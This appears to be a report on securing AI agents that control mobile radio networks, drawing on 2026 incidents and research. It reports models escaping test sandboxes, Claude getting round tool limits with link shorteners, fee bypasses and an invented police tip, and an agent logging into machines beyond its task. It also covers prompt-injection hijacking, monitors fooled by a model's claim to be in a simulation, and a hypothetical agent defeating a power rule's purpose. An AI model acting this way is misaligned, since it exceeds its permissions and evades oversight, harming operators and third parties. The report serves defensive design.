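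| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Some conditions favoured them, since AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and many operators' internal systems are probably less well protected.

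Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, is a closer match for critical infrastructure. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete it because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

Simulated networks may be easier to attack than real products. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, runs its tests on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

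In July 2026, OpenAI models used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment and reach the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also has its strongest models attack the containment before anything else can. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports findings including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be separate. A virtual machine has its own operating system kernel, so it normally separates programs more strongly than the containers that hold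 xApps.

In Anthropic's four cases, the models did not have to escape because the internet connection was already open. The company admits that it relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and it now wants that configuration verified before every test. A radio network operator can verify its traffic rules in the same way.

For a radio controller, the agent's set of tools probably matters most. Researchers have already found that correctly formed messages could trigger flaws in open-source controllers. An agent that could write and run programs next to those controllers might well find more flaws, while one that could only fetch a cell's load and submit a policy would have far fewer ways to look for them. The operator could also run the model on a separate machine whose only route to the controller carries the model's finished policies.

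### Permissions assume a task known in advance

The minimal scope for the energy saver was fairly easy to write because its job was the same every night, but a general network agent might need a log today and an antenna setting tomorrow. Granting the agent access to everything it could need is convenient, but it recreates the over-privileged application.

A narrow scope has its own problem when the agent finds another way to get what the rule was meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four kinds:

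- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, although some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the forms was an invented tip to the police. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in all its internal tests.

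Something similar to the link-shortening case could happen in a radio network. Suppose an operator forbids an agent to switch off a busy cell but lets it change transmit power and offsets. The agent could obey the rule but defeat its purpose by turning the power down until hardly any phone can use the cell. Nobody has reported a radio agent doing this, but the possibility suggests that limits should cover effects as well as commands. A rule that no action may leave a cell's users without adequate signal would prevent both switching the cell off and turning its power down too far, provided the platform can predict the effect.

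Ordinary access controls are still useful. In one test, OpenAI replayed earlier cases of misbehaviour with new monitoring in place. It reports that an agent noticed a missing resource and, without a good reason, logged into other machines in its owner's part of the computing cluster. The agent also tried machines belonging to other employees, but the boundary between employees kept it out. There was no boundary limiting the agent to its task.

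An agent's permissions are also valuable to anyone who can take control of it. The largest example so far is the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June, attackers infected an engineer's computer, but Binance noticed and replaced it. The attackers later used a fake job interview to get malware onto a second engineer's computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

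The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports an expert's view that the company's own AI became part of the attack. The published account doesn't establish what the tool was allowed to do, or whether the attackers misled its model or used it as the engineer could have. The other steps in the attack were familiar. Still, an internal assistant that many engineers can use, and that has more access than any of them, would be an obvious target at a mobile operator too. A sensible rule is that the agent may do only what both it and the person asking have permission to do.

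### When data becomes an instruction

An attacker may be able to control an agent without using an engineer's computer, by putting instructions in text the agent reads (prompt injection). The software around a language model usually joins the operator's goal, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps into one sequence of text. The model has learned to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in the sequence forces it to treat a log entry only as information. If the entry contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

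An ordinary xApp would compare a sentence in its input with a list of known values, or store it without processing it, but an agent that diagnoses faults has to interpret it. In a mobile network, outsiders could influence customer complaints, device names, suppliers' manuals and messages from a partner's agent. An attack through these sources resembles cross-app poisoning, in which a weak application's data steers a stronger one, but with a language model the false data could also change which task the agent is doing.

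The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how asking a programming agent to summarise a web page was enough to let the researcher, Johann Rehberger, take it over. Rehberger reports that the agent's safety classifier missed a chain of steps that each looked harmless. He concludes that the real boundary should be isolating the agent's computer and limiting its network connections.

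Designers can also limit what untrusted text is able to influence. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach labels to data and make ordinary software enforce them:

1. Each piece of data gets one label for how far the operator trusts its source and another for who may see it.
2. When the agent combines several pieces, the result gets the lowest trust and the strictest secrecy of any of them.
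3. Before a tool runs, the software compares the labels with a policy for that tool. It can refuse the call whatever the model has written.

If the agent read every complaint directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, so it could never act. The design therefore keeps untrusted text in a sealed variable, which the main model can pass around but not read. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and return an answer in a fixed format.

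In the energy saver, the main model could ask whether a complaint reports a power failure, with the second model allowed to answer only yes or no. A hostile complaint could produce the wrong answer, but it couldn't add a new order, because a yes or no carries just one bit of information. If the answer were one of the district's 40 cells, it could carry log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, which is enough for an attacker to choose the target. The operator would still need value limits on what happens to that cell.

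Debenedetti and colleagues, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separate the two kinds of input even more strictly. One model writes a small program from the user's request before it receives any outside data, so the data can't change the order of the steps. An agent with this protection completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of office agents, compared with 84% without it. That drop is modest for a radio network, where an unfinished task can usually wait for a person.

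*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding approach, which treats the model as untrusted and repairs the agent's software before deployment. The tool traces how sensitive data could reach an outgoing message, then narrows the permitted inputs, removes unnecessary access and restricts which tools each agent may call. The repaired applications leaked nothing under basic attacks and 91% less under heavier attacks. The same system generated the attacks and checked the repairs, so a determined person might extract more data. The tests measured data leaks but not harmful commands.

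Rules of this kind can have gaps. Willison (2026) describes one that lets Claude open only web addresses that the user typed or a search returned. This should stop the model from hiding private data in an address it made up, but a researcher found a gap in the rule. A software rule is still easier to fix than a model's judgement, because the developer can close the gap and test that it stays closed.

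### Settling conflicts assumes a list of parameters

Conflict settlement may need the fewest changes. A component that compares commands on E2 works the same way whether a language model or a ten-line script chose them, so it can still detect a direct conflict and apply a priority rule to settle it.

Methods that predict conflicts are less suited to agents. PACIFISTA, for example, compares records of how applications behaved in a test environment. An agent's record depends on the goals it had during testing, and a new goal could lead it to change a parameter it had never changed before. The operator would have to test combinations of goals and applications, and there could be far too many of them.

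An agent that loses a dispute might also try to get the same result another way. If it is blocked from lowering a cell's power, it could change the offset instead, much as Claude used a link-shortening service when a tool blocked its first attempt. A cooldown should therefore apply to the affected cell or phone, regardless of which parameter the agent tries to change next. The framework by Adamczyk and Kliks already takes a similar approach by grouping parameters that influence the same part of the network.

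Agents could also settle disputes among themselves in ordinary language before any command reaches the conflict component. That might prevent some conflicts, but if one agent persuades another to give way, the component will find no contradiction in their commands, and the operator's ranking of applications will have no effect. No published test in this area has tried conflict settlement on a persistent agent, so all of this is inference.

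### Monitoring assumes a baseline

Riggio's policy monitor compares an rApp's recent policies with its earlier ones. This works less well for an agent, whose behaviour should change when its goal changes. A high alarm threshold would miss gradual harm, and a low one would trigger an alarm at every new instruction.

An agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, which gives monitors something extra to check. This is useful but unreliable. When Anthropic tested monitors on its past incidents, one kind that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to judge that there was no real harm. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives.

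The monitors that did best in Anthropic's tests block actions before they happen. They reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents, though the company already knew about those cases, which made the test easier. Anthropic also advises giving the monitor the exact scope of the task. This removes much of the need for a baseline, because a rule such as "this agent may change only these 12 cells" works immediately. The rule won't catch a bad decision within that scope, so the operator still needs to watch dropped calls and service quality, using figures the agent can't write.

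Searching records afterwards is a poor substitute for containment. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs that might have had internet access, and missed one incident because the search didn't include some records. The second search began with about 481 million records, and a first pass selected 9.2 million of them for closer review. A mobile operator would have far fewer records, but it could also miss an incident if one of its agents keeps its logs somewhere the search doesn't cover.

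Once a monitor raises an alarm, something has to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. Radio network operators could copy this shutdown on failure, since base stations should keep working without the agent.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a research cluster but slow for a radio setting. The power agent in AgentRAN needs 11 seconds to cross its permitted range, so it could cross that range three times before it stopped. Limits on the size of each change therefore have to take effect before the alarm.

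### Why a radio network may be easier to protect

Most of the alarming cases involve agents with a web browser, a programming environment or both. A radio agent needs neither. Its commands can be short forms with fixed fields, and the platform can reject any value outside a set range. By contrast, an office agent allowed to send email can write almost anything to almost anyone.

The energy saver shows how large this advantage could be. Its example scope allowed it to switch 12 listed cells, with no more than four off at once. That leaves 794 possible combinations:

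1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 = 794

There are 794 possible combinations with up to four cells off. An operator could simulate them all in advance and ban any that leave a gap in coverage. Even if text in a log file persuaded the agent to try a combination outside the approved list, the agent could not apply it. This is a calculation based on invented limits, not an experiment, but it shows a difference from office agents, whose possible emails nobody could list in full.

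An rApp that changes a few cells an hour also leaves time to run a simulation, do a second check or call an engineer. If the agent fails completely, the base stations should keep working, perhaps with a higher electricity bill. A company that runs its customer service on agents may have no such fallback.

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. This has some support from Anthropic, which believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An operator with tight traffic rules and few credentials to steal would start from a much better position.

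### Why those advantages may not last

The form-filling agent is safe partly because it is limited, but operators will want it to do more. Language models are appealing because they can read logs, manuals and complaints that ordinary programs can't use, but all of these sources bring free text back in. A supplier may also ask for a programming tool so that the agent can analyse faults, which would make the evidence from Zero Energy much more relevant.

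Fixed formats offer limited protection, because correctly formed messages can still trigger software flaws or carry harmful values. Simulating 794 combinations for an ordinary night wouldn't show which ones are acceptable during a concert, a flood or a failure at a neighbouring site, because the list would be different.

An agent in a slow control loop can still cause trouble quickly elsewhere. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was well under a day, while an rApp might run for months. An hour between policies gives a reviewer time to check the next policy, but an agent with the wrong tools can use that hour to explore.

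The fallback might also weaken. If an agent handles faults every night, engineers get less practice at it, and nobody may notice that the base stations' standard settings are out of date. If every district uses the same model, one misleading document or bad update could affect them all at once. An operator can reduce both risks by regularly running the network without the agent and by introducing updates one district at a time.

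The optimistic case seems right for agents that read numbers and fill in forms within tested limits, but it is much weaker for agents that read outside text, run code and change the network without approval. The difference is in how the operator connects the agent, so a supplier's assurance that its model is well behaved shouldn't decide whether the optimistic case applies.

### Official guidance

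Government advice mostly predates the incidents of summer 2026, but much of it applies to them. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water plants. The agencies ask operators to understand AI's particular risks, check whether a job needs AI, set up clear governance, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

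Two of their recommendations apply directly to agents. They advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology. They also suggest sending selected data out to an AI system, so that it needs no permanent connection into the control network. Designs in which a model reads summaries and returns a proposal fit this advice fairly well, but letting agents continuously adjust the network is harder to reconcile with it.

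Advice specifically for agents is newer and more general. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework that recommends limiting an agent's tools, data and autonomy beforehand, and choosing points at which a person must approve its actions. That month, the US standards institute NIST asked companies and researchers for information on securing agents. In December, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

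AI developers' own standards are also unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It treats them as a goal because the company can't yet make its arguments as rigorous as those industries do. A mobile operator that asks an agent's supplier for such an argument should expect gaps in it.

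The December 2025 guidance also leaves operators to decide what counts as a safety decision in a mobile network. Choosing which spare cell to switch off at 3 a.m. probably isn't one, but deciding whether to switch off the only cell that can carry a village's emergency calls almost certainly is. An operator can follow the guidance by leaving that cell out of the agent's scope.
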